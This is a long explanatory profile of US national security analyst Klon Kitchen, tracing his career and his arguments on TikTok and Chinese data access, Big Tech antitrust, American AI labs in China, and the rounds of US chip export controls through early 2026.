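# Klon Kitchen on AI, chips and US national security

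## Kitchen's career, his newsletter and the policy background

Klon Kitchen is an American national security analyst who writes about Chinese apps, semiconductors, cyberattacks and the military use of artificial intelligence. He spent more than 15 years as an intelligence officer, advised a US senator, and then worked at two of Washington's main conservative think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Since early 2023 he has led the technology policy practice of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington firm that advises companies on national security policy.

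Kitchen has testified to Congress several times, as Aspen Digital notes in its profile *Klon Kitchen*, including at a Senate hearing in 2019 on TikTok and American data and a House hearing in 2023 on military AI. He appeals as a witness probably because he has worked in the intelligence agencies and on Senate staff, and explains technical subjects to people who are not engineers. Companies want much the same knowledge to work out what the government will do next.

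### Career

Kitchen first worked in counterterrorism. *Klon Kitchen*, a profile from the National Security Institute, gives the fullest list of his intelligence posts. The institute is a center at George Mason University's law school, where he has also been a fellow. He was the Defense Intelligence Agency's lead analyst on al Qaeda's senior leadership. He also assessed programs at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and worked on cyber strategy at the National Counterterrorism Center. When Beacon Global Strategies (2023) announced his appointment, it also listed work on covert action and counterproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also deployed to several combat zones. Neither account dates the individual posts.

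He then became national security adviser to Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican who entered the Senate in January 2015. Kitchen also ran the staff of the Senate Banking Committee's subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance. The Banking Committee oversees export controls, including those on chips. In June 2026 it heard David Feith (2026), whose *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* argued for such controls in the AI competition with China.

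While working for Sasse, Kitchen helped create the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress set up in 2018 to devise a national strategy for cyber conflict. Beacon Global Strategies and the National Security Institute both described his role this way. Beacon's current biography, *Klon Kitchen*, goes further and credits him with "crafting the strategic blueprint" for American cyber defense. The earlier wording is safer because Kitchen left the Senate for Heritage in 2018 and the commission did not publish its strategy until March 2020.

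Kitchen was the Heritage Foundation's first senior fellow for technology, national security and science policy. Heritage said that in this post he led its first organization-wide effort on technology. During the coronavirus pandemic, most likely in 2020, Heritage opened a Center for Technology Policy with Kitchen as its first director. The center's agenda covered national security and domestic questions, including the personal data that companies and governments collect and the guardrails that AI needs.

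He then moved to AEI, probably in 2021. Jonah Goldberg introduced him as a "newly minted AEI fellow" in the podcast episode *Kitchen Sync Realism*, but the episode's page has no date.

Kitchen is probably still a fellow at AEI, but his biographies differ, and the evidence that he is comes from his employer, Beacon. An undated biography on Beacon's website lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at AEI, meaning an affiliated scholar who does not work there full time. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, prints almost the same text, so it is not independent confirmation. The National Security Institute's profile calls him a senior fellow at AEI and omits Beacon, so it is evidently old. The institute's list of his output shows AEI articles nearly every week in the spring of 2024, the last of them on July 6.

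### The Kitchen Sync

Kitchen's newsletter, *The Kitchen Sync*, is the best place to read his reactions to current events. In *The Kitchen Sync is on Substack!* (2021), he recalled that it began as an informal mailing, "more of a conversation among friends". By then it was several years old, and he said its subscribers included curious laypeople, senior policymakers, military and intelligence leaders and company executives. The first issue on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters, came out on February 8, 2021.

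On Mondays, Kitchen sent all readers a free briefing on the week's main stories, in text and audio. He planned a Friday discussion for paying subscribers, along with longer "deep dives" into research. Most Monday issues covered three stories. The April 26, 2021 issue covered "an endless frontier", a chip deal on hold and the European Union's action on AI. The European Commission had proposed regulating AI the week before. Some issues also explained a technical term. One listed on The Dispatch's author page, *Klon Kitchen*, explains the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

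In his newsletter *The Current*, Kitchen wrote about Chinese access to Americans' data as news, then as a policy question, and eventually called for a TikTok ban. In the week of March 15, 2021, he published a deep dive on Chinese assurances about data, whose summary called access to Americans' data through TikTok and Huawei "a real problem". On April 16, he asked readers whether the United States should ban data sales to "unfriendly" governments. His last issue, in early 2023, ended with the postscript "Ban TikTok!"

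In early 2022 Kitchen moved his newsletter to The Dispatch, a conservative digital media company founded by Stephen Hayes and Jonah Goldberg. He announced the move in *An Important Update*, writing that it was "all about impact" because The Dispatch could put his work before tens of thousands of readers. *The Current* replaced *The Kitchen Sync* on March 3, 2022. Kitchen's *In Appreciation* warned that after the first couple of weeks only paying subscribers would receive the new newsletter.

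He gave up *The Current* when he joined Beacon, but later revived the old title, *The Kitchen Sync*. Reletter's directory entry for it shows a later Substack post titled "The Kitchen Sync on LinkedIn", which suggests that the newsletter moved to LinkedIn. The National Security Institute listed an April 1, 2024, article on AI's demand for energy as coming from *The Kitchen Sync*, then attributed it to AEI in a later version of the list. The newsletter and his AEI column may have shared material by then. There is no firm evidence of an issue after 2024, so the newsletter may have stopped.

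### Beacon and the question of commercial interest

Beacon was founded in 2013. Its staff come largely from the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and Congress, and it sells their understanding of how national security officials make decisions. A company might want to know whether a rule is coming, how to win a government contract, or whom to talk to about either. Beacon Global Strategies (2026) now says it helps companies reduce risk and grow, and it added an energy practice in July 2026.

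Beacon's practice closest to the chip debate is newer than Kitchen's own. The firm opened its Export Control and Industrial Strategy Practice in January 2026 under Meghan Harris, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026). Harris had worked on export controls at the White House and at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces them. Harris had also worked for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the US chip industry's trade association. Kevin Kurland, a senior adviser to the practice, had spent almost three decades at BIS. Kurland offered to help clients anticipate rule changes and inform "policy decisions before they happen". The second service means putting a company's case to officials while a rule is still open.

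In *Farewell (But Not Goodbye)*, his last column for The Dispatch, Kitchen told readers that in the job he would be "advising and representing, among others, several technology companies". He said he would have to advocate for those clients as effectively as he could, and that no disclaimer would then let him "credibly claim independence", so he gave up the newsletter. He kept the AEI fellowship and said he would go on writing about emerging technology and national security there and in op-eds.

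Kitchen comments on policies that affect the kind of company Beacon advises. He named no clients, and Beacon named none when it announced his appointment or its export control practice, so readers of those announcements cannot tell which of his recommendations would help or hurt a client. This does not establish why he holds any particular view. He was arguing about TikTok and the size of American technology companies at Heritage, years before he joined Beacon, and readers can compare his later writing with those older texts.

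### What AI chips do and who makes them

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs for video games, where a computer has to work out the color of millions of pixels for every frame. Neural networks also need many simultaneous calculations, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. To train a model, a company runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts its parameters, often many billions of them, a little at each step. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. The finished model also uses chips each time it answers a user.

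A shortage of chips therefore limits both how good a country's models can be and how many people can use them. American companies face this shortage too. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. CNAS concluded that the shortage gives Washington more leverage over where chips go and more reason to use it.

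No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading ones but doesn't manufacture them. Its main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialized memory beside the processor. Part of Nvidia's strength is its software. The America First Policy Institute, in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, points to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, which AI developers prefer and which ties them to its chips.

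Lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. China cannot buy them. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) attributes this to US and allied controls, which it says have also held the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. But the paper also finds a gap in the 2022 rules. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has kept acquiring older machines that use deep ultraviolet light and has put them to new uses. These machines can print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, though this slows production and causes more defects. The controls have therefore made advanced chips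 scarce and costly for China but have not stopped it from making them.

### How an export licence works

Most American exports do not need a licence. Whether one is required depends on what the product is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of sensitive products, and exporters check their product's technical characteristics against it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, including Huawei. Sales to them need a licence even if other buyers could receive the same product without one.

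If the rules require a licence, the seller applies to BIS and describes the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can consult the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which may disagree with it and with each other. Officials then approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as a ban on resale. The regulations often set the default in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", officials are expected to refuse unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise, while under "case-by-case review" they have no default answer. A government can therefore tighten or loosen its policy considerably without changing the list of products. This discretion is one reason companies pay former BIS officials for advice.

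US export rules also cover some products that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a manufacturer in Taiwan may need the US government's permission to supply a customer in China. The rules of October 7, 2022 applied these powers to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole.

### Why Washington sees China as its main technology rival

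China is a major US trading partner with a large technology industry and armed forces that the United States might one day have to fight. According to the Bill Walton Show's *Klon Kitchen* page, which introduces a 2019 interview, China is deeply integrated into the American economy, unlike Russia, Iran and North Korea. Washington can cut most trade with North Korea at little cost to itself, but each restriction on trade with China takes revenue from some American company.

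A bipartisan commission created by Congress concluded in 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former deputy defense secretary Robert Work led the commission, and the Wilson Center's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* quotes its conclusion. The concern with chips follows from this. CNAS (2025) wanted Washington to spread American computing power among its partners while denying China any that could give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage.

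China's leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Critics of export controls argue that cutting China off speeds up its drive to make its own chips, and that continued sales would keep it dependent. Perry World House responds that China buys the best American chips it can get while building up its own industry. If that is right, continued sales would not keep China dependent in the long run, though a ban might still make Chinese companies work faster.

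Kitchen settled early on a view of Chinese companies' role in this rivalry. At Heritage he called Huawei an extension of the Chinese government and a part of "civil-military fusion", Beijing's policy of having the state and industry work together to increase the Communist Party's power. On this view, American officials cannot treat a Chinese company as an ordinary business, whatever its managers intend. The policy exists, but that does not establish how far it governs a particular company's conduct, especially if most of the company's users are outside China.

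## TikTok, American data and the case against breaking up Big Tech, from 2018

TikTok was a hard case for Kitchen's view that Chinese companies serve the Chinese state. Its owner, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing, but TikTok's users live elsewhere. In 2019 the company said it stored Americans' data in the United States, with a backup in Singapore, but Kitchen argued that this made little difference.

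### The Senate testimony of 2019

On November 5, 2019, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on the technology industry's ties to China. TikTok and Apple declined to send anyone. Kitchen's written statement, *Cybersecurity Threats to Corporate and Personal Data* (2019), does not mention TikTok. It covers cybercrime, ransomware and Chinese economic espionage, and makes a general case about Chinese companies.

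Kitchen, a former intelligence officer, began by comparing technology companies with his old profession. Intelligence officers collect information to understand, predict and shape what people do, and technology companies do much the same under names such as "market research". Chinese law also requires companies to help the intelligence services and lets those services force their way into any server in the country, so a company's own intentions hardly matter. In his words, "the only safe assumption" is that Beijing will exploit whatever Chinese companies collect and hold on Chinese servers.

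This argument is about what Beijing can do, so it doesn't depend on proof that Beijing has done it. But it covers only data on Chinese servers, and TikTok said all its data centers were outside China. Kitchen addressed that gap under questioning. When Hawley suggested that Beijing could order ByteDance to hand over Americans' data, Kitchen called this "without a doubt true", according to Next TV's *Hawley Rakes TikTok, Apple Over Cybersecurity Coals*. When Hawley asked how the United States could make sure Chinese apps were not sending data to China, he replied, "I'm not sure we can." He thought that anyone who expected a Chinese company to refuse Beijing, even one with American offices, misunderstood how the Chinese government works.

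One of Kitchen's predictions was wrong. He told the senators that a new Chinese cybersecurity law would take effect in January 2020 and end all private or encrypted communication in China, with "no exemptions" for foreign companies. The Jakarta Post's *Apple, TikTok faulted by US Republican senator over China ties* (2019) repeated his warning that every company operating there would have to give the government access to its data. He did not name the law, but he probably meant China's Cryptography Law, which took effect on January 1, 2020 and expressly allows companies and citizens to use commercial encryption. Chinese authorities have sweeping powers to demand data, but foreign companies in China did not lose all confidentiality that January.

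Kitchen was also brief about what Beijing would do with the data. Hawley raised the possibility that China could use it to train autonomous weapons to identify targets, while Kitchen spoke of repression inside China, where he said the government used "compliant companies" to persecute dissidents and religious minorities on a large scale. That is a serious charge against those companies, but it does not explain how an American teenager's viewing history would harm the United States.

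Kitchen addressed his written requests to the administration rather than Congress. He wanted officials to share more of what they knew about Chinese technology with industry, state publicly which laws and business practices would disqualify a supplier, and block foreign products that gave hostile governments a way into American data. He wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to stop companies with a record of insecure products from investing. He also asked the armed forces and intelligence agencies to prepare to work over networks that China owned. Most of this was about Huawei and 5G mobile networks, the subject of a paper he had published at Heritage that April. Two weeks later, Hawley went further with a bill to stop sensitive personal data from flowing to China, which Congress did not pass. *Senator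 Hawley Introduces Bill to Address National Security Concerns* (2019), published by his office, cited the hearing.

Kitchen applied the argument to TikTok by name in 2020. In *The New Superpowers*, an essay for National Affairs, he wrote that Chinese law applied even to the data that TikTok, WeChat and Alibaba collected on Americans. On "60 Minutes" that November, he asked viewers to imagine that China "had distributed 100 million sensors around the United States", each collecting names, home addresses, friends and viewing habits from the phone of anyone who walked past, and said "that's precisely what TikTok is" (Heritage Foundation, *Heritage Tech Expert Exposes TikTok’s China Ties on ‘60 Minutes’*, 2020).

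The comparison is vivid but inexact, because people choose to install TikTok, and the app needs their permission to access their contacts or location. It better fits the tracking code that TikTok, like Meta and Google, supplies to other websites. That code sends TikTok data about visitors even if they don't have the app open.

### Legal power and evidence of transfer

Kitchen's reading of Chinese law has held up well. The fullest test of his wider argument is a 2024 study of TikTok as a security risk by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The study, *TikTok*, agreed that Beijing's power over ByteDance sets the company apart from other foreign owners. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work, covers operations abroad, and allows the detention of people who refuse. Executives have reason to take such powers seriously, because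 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for months in 2020 after he criticized the authorities.

But DFRLab found no public evidence that China had used TikTok systematically to spy on Americans, though there is good evidence that company employees looked at Americans' data. In 2022 BuzzFeed obtained recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, in which employees said colleagues in China regularly looked at US user data. The same year Forbes reported that ByteDance employees had accessed the data of several American journalists, including their IP addresses, to find out who was leaking to them. Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive, alleged that Communist Party officials had a "superuser" login, used it in 2018 to identify protesters in Hong Kong, and also had access to US data through a "backdoor channel". TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress that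 the company had never received a Chinese request for American data and would refuse one.

The leaked recordings support what Kitchen said under questioning. Storing a file in Virginia does little to protect it if employees in Beijing can open it. The last step, from ByteDance to the Chinese state, remains unproven, and outsiders would probably not see it if it happened. Kitchen would act on the state's power to get the data, without proof that it has done so. That is reasonable for a government choosing equipment for its own networks, where caution does little harm, but harder to justify when the remedy may take away an app that about 150 million Americans were using.

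DFRLab also questioned whether TikTok collects unusual data. The cybersecurity firm Internet 2.0 ranked TikTok above almost every other social network for the amount of data it gathers. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found no sign that the app took data without permission and judged it to be within industry norms. Meta's privacy policy covers nearly the same categories of data.

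### Data brokers and privacy law

DFRLab's strongest objection was that TikTok's data "pales in comparison" with what China can steal or buy elsewhere. Chinese hackers have already stolen millions of records from the US government's personnel office, the health insurer Anthem, the credit bureau Equifax and the Marriott hotel chain. China could also buy data from brokers, which combine and sell records from apps, shops, phone companies and public registers. One broker, Acxiom, advertises information on 2.5 billion people, with up to 11,000 details on each.

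This objection shows that Kitchen's remedies were too narrow, but it does not refute him, because Beijing's ability to buy Americans' data from brokers is no reason to let it get data through ByteDance. If the danger is that Beijing holds the data, it makes no difference whether ByteDance collected it or an American broker sold it. Yet none of Kitchen's five requests in 2019 dealt with American companies that sell data. In April 2021 he did ask his newsletter's readers about banning sales to unfriendly governments, and such a ban follows directly from his argument.

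Congress has since adopted one. The package of laws passed in April 2024 that forced the sale of TikTok also barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule added limits on bulk transfers a year later. DFRLab had described such sales as "perfectly legal", which is no longer true. The ban is hard to enforce, though, because a broker can sell to a buyer in a third country who quietly passes the data on.

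A general privacy law would go deeper by limiting what companies collect, because nobody can buy or steal data that was never collected. Kitchen wrote about one such proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, for AEI in April 2024. It would have made companies collect less data and secure what they kept. American Action Forum's *Where Congress Stands on the American Privacy Rights Act* warned that the bill might fail over three old disputes: whether federal law should override state laws, whether individuals could sue, and whether to include other privacy legislation for minors. The bill did fail, and its successor in the House, the SECURE Data Act, ran into the dispute over state laws again. At a hearing on the new bill, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Jan Schakowsky, complained that Republicans had shut her party out, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Commerce,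 Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, called weak federal rules that override state laws worse than no federal law. That objection also matters for security, because replacing strict state limits with looser federal ones could leave more data for China to steal.

### The forced sale of TikTok

In February 2023 Kitchen told a House committee that American science and industry were "hemorrhaging data and intellectual property" through Chinese companies, including TikTok. On March 13, 2024, the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill that would require ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it removed from American app stores. Kitchen discussed the bill on MSNBC three days later. Smith and Harding (2024) defended it for Heritage in *Conservatives Have Been Warning About TikTok for Years*, arguing that it was not a blanket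 ban and applied only to apps controlled by four named adversaries.

President Biden signed the law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The justices relied on the risk to Americans' data and accepted that the government could act on what China might do with ByteDance. Kitchen had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2019. President Trump postponed enforcement several times while his administration arranged a sale, which closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, each took 15 percent of a new American company that runs the US app. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

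The sale addresses much of Kitchen's concern. ByteDance no longer controls the company that holds Americans' data, and Oracle is responsible for securing that data. But ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company and still runs advertising and online shopping on the US app, which require some knowledge of users. If no Chinese company can refuse Beijing, as Kitchen says, then Beijing can get any data that still reaches ByteDance, however small ByteDance's stake in the new company. The sale will satisfy him only if the new owners let very little data reach ByteDance and outsiders can verify this.

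### The case for large American companies

Kitchen treats the largest American technology companies as a national asset for much the same reason he distrusts Chinese ones. In *The New Superpowers* he wrote that private companies now know more about individuals and societies than any spy agency, and that governments depend on them for AI and other military technology. Washington can't compel companies to serve the state as Beijing does, so Kitchen thought it should persuade them by sharing intelligence and offering contracts. In return, he wanted American companies to "choose sides" and stop giving in to Beijing's demands for the sake of the Chinese market.

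Kitchen was writing for conservatives, many of whom wanted to punish these companies for removing right-wing posts. He shared some of their complaint. In *Section 230—Mend It, Don’t End It*, Kitchen (2020) accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of squandering public trust through inconsistent and often political moderation. He wanted Congress to narrow Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but not repeal it.

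His direct case against breakups came a year later, after he had moved to AEI and before he worked for Beacon. He published *Invoking ‘Big Tech’ as an accusation can endanger American security* (2021) in The Hill that October and sent it to his newsletter's readers as *“Big Tech” Could Be A Big Advantage*. He starts by noting that private companies do about 75 percent of American research and development, including most of the work on technologies that national security needs. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Intel and Microsoft together spent $140 billion on research and development in the previous year, while the Pentagon spent $109 billion. He argues that the companies could afford this because they were profitable, "and they are profitable because they are big," so breaking them up for their size would weaken the United States against China.

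The figures show that these companies have money, but not how much of it goes to anything the armed forces could use, since they also count research on phones, advertising and online shopping. The claim about profit is weaker still. A company can be profitable because its size makes it efficient or because it has shut out its rivals, and if it has shut out its rivals, a breakup might produce more research.

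### The antitrust reply

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, had already argued the opposite in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020). He wrote that the largest tech companies were not competing with China on America's behalf. Google had opened an AI center in Beijing, Apple made its phones in China, and Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government. He argued that relying on a few huge companies that all want Chinese customers gives Beijing leverage over the United States, and that if there were many smaller companies instead, some would stay out of China.

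Sitaraman drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a monopolist has less reason to invent something new, because the new product will partly replace sales it already makes. AT&T's engineers developed recording devices in the 1930s that could have become answering machines, but managers held them back for fear that people would make fewer calls. Sitaraman also anticipated the claim that AI needs scale, and replied that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp and that the government could pay for more research itself.

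Heritage adopted much of this view after Kitchen left. The Week's *The empty conservative panic over Big Tech* (2022) noted that Heritage was now recommending a use of antitrust law that it had opposed in 2020. Writing for Heritage that October, Ellis and Frederick (2022) attacked the security argument in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*. They pointed to Apple's reported 2016 agreement to invest about $275 billion in China's economy and technology, and to its transfer of Chinese users' iCloud data and encryption keys to servers in China. They named Anduril, Shield AI and SpaceX as newer companies that did more for defense. They also cited a Politico report that all 12 former officials who had signed a letter against the antitrust bills had ties to the industry. Kitchen had relied on that letter in his article.

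Kitchen had conceded part of this in advance. He called the companies' support for China "disturbing" and wrote of Apple's "near-total capitulation" to Chinese demands for surveillance and data. But he argued that these faults "do not justify blowing up an industry" that produces a tenth of national output. He would correct a company's conduct in China directly, without breaking it up. That is a fair distinction, but it needs a policy to go with it, and patriotic appeals had not moved Apple. Sitaraman's alternative has a gap too, because smaller companies with thin margins might need Chinese customers even more. He acknowledged this possibility but dismissed it because the existing giants were so eager for China, which doesn't show how smaller companies would behave.

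The growth of AI companies since then partly supports both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small companies and overtook much larger ones, as the critics would expect. But they relied on money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which fits Kitchen's argument. An antitrust policy that encouraged new companies without cutting off that investment would address most of both sides' concerns.

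### The antitrust cases

Kitchen wrote in 2021 that companies that break antitrust law should answer for it. In *The New Superpowers*, a statement to the House science committee, Kitchen (2023) said national security must not become a "get out of jail free" card. In early 2025, after a judge had ruled that its search business was an illegal monopoly, Google told the Justice Department that a breakup would harm national security. An opinion writer in The Washington Times (2025) complained that Google had not explained how. By Kitchen's standard, an unsupported claim like this should carry little weight.

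In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. In November another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Google and the commission appealed in January 2026. A third judge had found that Google illegally monopolized parts of online advertising, and the Justice Department wanted the company to sell its advertising exchange. The Justice Department's case against Apple and the commission's case against Amazon were still awaiting trial.

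At the start of 2026, no court had ordered any of these companies to break up, so Kitchen's prediction that a breakup would weaken the United States remained untested. He accepts that a company should answer for breaking the law, but he does not say in his article whether he would still object to a breakup if a judge decided it was the right remedy, a question the Google rulings raise.

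## Chip export controls and the AI competition with China, from 2021

In August 2021, two months before he argued against breaking up American companies, Kitchen called for them to stop doing AI research in China. He and Bill Drexel, a research assistant at AEI, made the case in *Pull US AI Research Out of China* (2021), published in Defense One, an online magazine about defense. They thought the Chinese state could use the research for hacking, surveillance and weapons. A year later Washington cut China off from the most advanced chips, and Kitchen soon urged it to go further.

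### American AI labs in China

Kitchen and Drexel's main figure came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that 10 percent of the AI labs of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China at the end of 2020. Microsoft's lab in Beijing was its largest outside the United States. In 2018 researchers there published work with the National University of Defense Technology, which China's military runs. Kitchen and Drexel thought the work had clear uses in surveillance and censorship. They also cited the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2019 that Google's AI center in China was indirectly helping the Chinese military. Google objected, and its chief executive later told Congress that the center had closed.

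The joint research with a military university is the strongest of this evidence because it shows a direct link. The 10 percent figure is weaker because it counts labs regardless of what they worked on or how many people they employed. The rest of the article mostly applies Kitchen's 2019 argument about Chinese law to American companies, and adds that they must also report any security flaws they find.

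Kitchen and Drexel called the labs an urgent problem, but their proposals were milder than the headline and did not include a law to close them. One proposed law would require companies working in China to give detailed assurances that the Chinese government could not exploit their staff, data or research for cyberattacks or repression. Another would bar companies that contract with the Chinese government from working for the US government. The required assurances might have closed the labs anyway, because no company could honestly promise that Beijing would never make its Chinese employees cooperate.

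Microsoft's Beijing lab also provides the best argument for scientific exchange. In 2015 its researchers invented ResNet, a way of building neural networks with many more layers, which made them much better at tasks such as image recognition. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that studied China's economy, described how ResNet won two major image recognition contests and became part of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's champion Go program. The researchers published the method, so American companies could use it as freely as Chinese ones.

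The inventors mostly stayed in China. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's AI lab in California, but Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that the US government put on the Entity List in 2019. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* agrees with Kitchen on this point, arguing that Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance.

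Closing a few company labs would have ended only a small part of the exchange. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a count of 64,325 AI publications co-written by American and Chinese researchers between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times the number co-written by American and British researchers. CSET's *Mapping U.S. Multinationals’ Global AI R&D Activity* warned that data on where companies do research was not enough to determine whether research abroad helps or harms national security. A ban on joint work with Chinese military universities would have addressed Kitchen and Drexel's best example and given up much less than a general withdrawal.

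### Algorithms, data and hardware

Kitchen divided the AI competition with China into algorithms, data and hardware (the chips that models run on) in *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, his written statement to a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023. He said that a year earlier he would have given the United States the lead in algorithms and China the lead in data, and called hardware a "jump ball" that either side could win. Since then BIS had issued the October 7 rules and OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and he now thought the United States could "surge ahead".

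Kitchen had become more confident about algorithms, because large language models came out of American computer science and the best researchers still wanted to work in the United States. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers and the Pentagon, agreed. According to the hearing's transcript, *Man and Machine* (2024), Wang said that Americans had invented both ChatGPT and the transformer design behind it.

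A country can lose its advantage in talent, though, if researchers leave. A congressman worried that American universities were educating Chinese students who would take their knowledge home. Kitchen agreed there was some risk, but cited CSET research that the vast majority of foreign research students, including Chinese ones, stay in the West for their careers. In 2021 he had objected to American labs in China, but he saw Chinese researchers in America as mostly a gain. That gain may be shrinking. In 2026 the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

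Kitchen had been unsure about hardware because American companies design the best chips but have most of them made "deep within China's sphere of influence", chiefly in Taiwan. He changed his mind because both parties in Congress supported restricting China's access to advanced GPUs. But export controls don't solve his original problem, because they can keep a Taiwanese factory from supplying China but don't protect it from a Chinese blockade or invasion.

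His argument about data was the weakest. In 2022 he had counted the Chinese government's access to enormous amounts of information about its own people as an advantage for China. But language models learn largely from the open internet, so he thought a state's private data might matter less. He also hoped that censorship and repression would distort much of what China collects and hold back its AI. At the hearing he also cited synthetic data, which AI models generate to train other models, but he called this partly "aspirational" and doubted that the technology was ready.

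The open internet gives the United States no lead, because Chinese developers can copy it too. Censorship has not damaged their models in the way Kitchen hoped. *Our AI Race with China* (Rosen 2026), an article for AEI, describes a study in which European researchers removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model, which then answered freely on every subject that Beijing had tried to suppress. In that case, the censorship was a layer on top of the model and had left what the model learned intact. Wang wrongly expected China to "squash" much of the technology because it was too hard to censor.

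Wang argued more convincingly that none of this matters much for weapons. He said consumer models have been trained on almost no military data, so they would do poorly on military problems without more training, and Chinese surveillance records would be "of very limited help." The American armed forces generate 22 terabytes of data a day because they have the largest fleet of military hardware, but they overwrite or lose most of it. Wang called military data currently a jump ball, and thought the Pentagon could win it by collecting its data in one place and labeling it.

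Scale AI sells that kind of labeling, so Wang had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, and Kitchen said he completely agreed. He thought tactical uses would depend mainly on carefully prepared data from the armed forces, with synthetic data only as a supplement. This also weakens Senator Hawley's 2019 concern that China would use Americans' personal data to train autonomous weapons.

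### Controls in rounds

Kitchen treated export controls as something to adjust repeatedly. When the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, told him that Chinese companies could still buy the second-best chips, Kitchen replied that the October 7 rules were "the first tranche". He said government and industry were working out how to tighten them, and he had "high confidence" they would find the right way. Wang was more concerned, noting that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of GPUs that year.

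The gap Gallagher described arose because the rules set technical limits that Nvidia could design chips to meet. In 2022 BIS set limits on a chip's computing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. BIS blocked the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the chip policy researcher Lennart Heim called this "the typical game", in which new chips appear just below whatever limit the government sets.

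Each loophole has a lasting effect, because chips that China buys legally keep working after the rules change. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for almost seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. The institute found that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled Washington in early 2025, had trained them largely on H800s and H20s. It also described an enforcement failure in which Huawei used shell companies to get more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits, from TSMC. Kitchen was right that no government could foresee every loophole, but gradual tightening works only if the government closes each one quickly.

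In 2025 the United States began to loosen chip controls as well as tighten them. In April the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia told investors it would lose $5.5 billion, according to *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough* (Kahn, 2025). By summer the administration had reversed the restriction during trade negotiations with Beijing. Jake Sullivan, who had been President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that such controls "should not be up for negotiation". In September China ordered its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

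In January 2026 BIS eased the export rules for the H200 chip. Officials had previously presumed they would deny applications to sell it to China, but would now review them case by case, with conditions on testing and volume. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China and nine times over the earlier limit. Kitchen's confidence in 2023 had rested on a bipartisan consensus that each revision would tighten the rules, and the H200 decision broke with that consensus.

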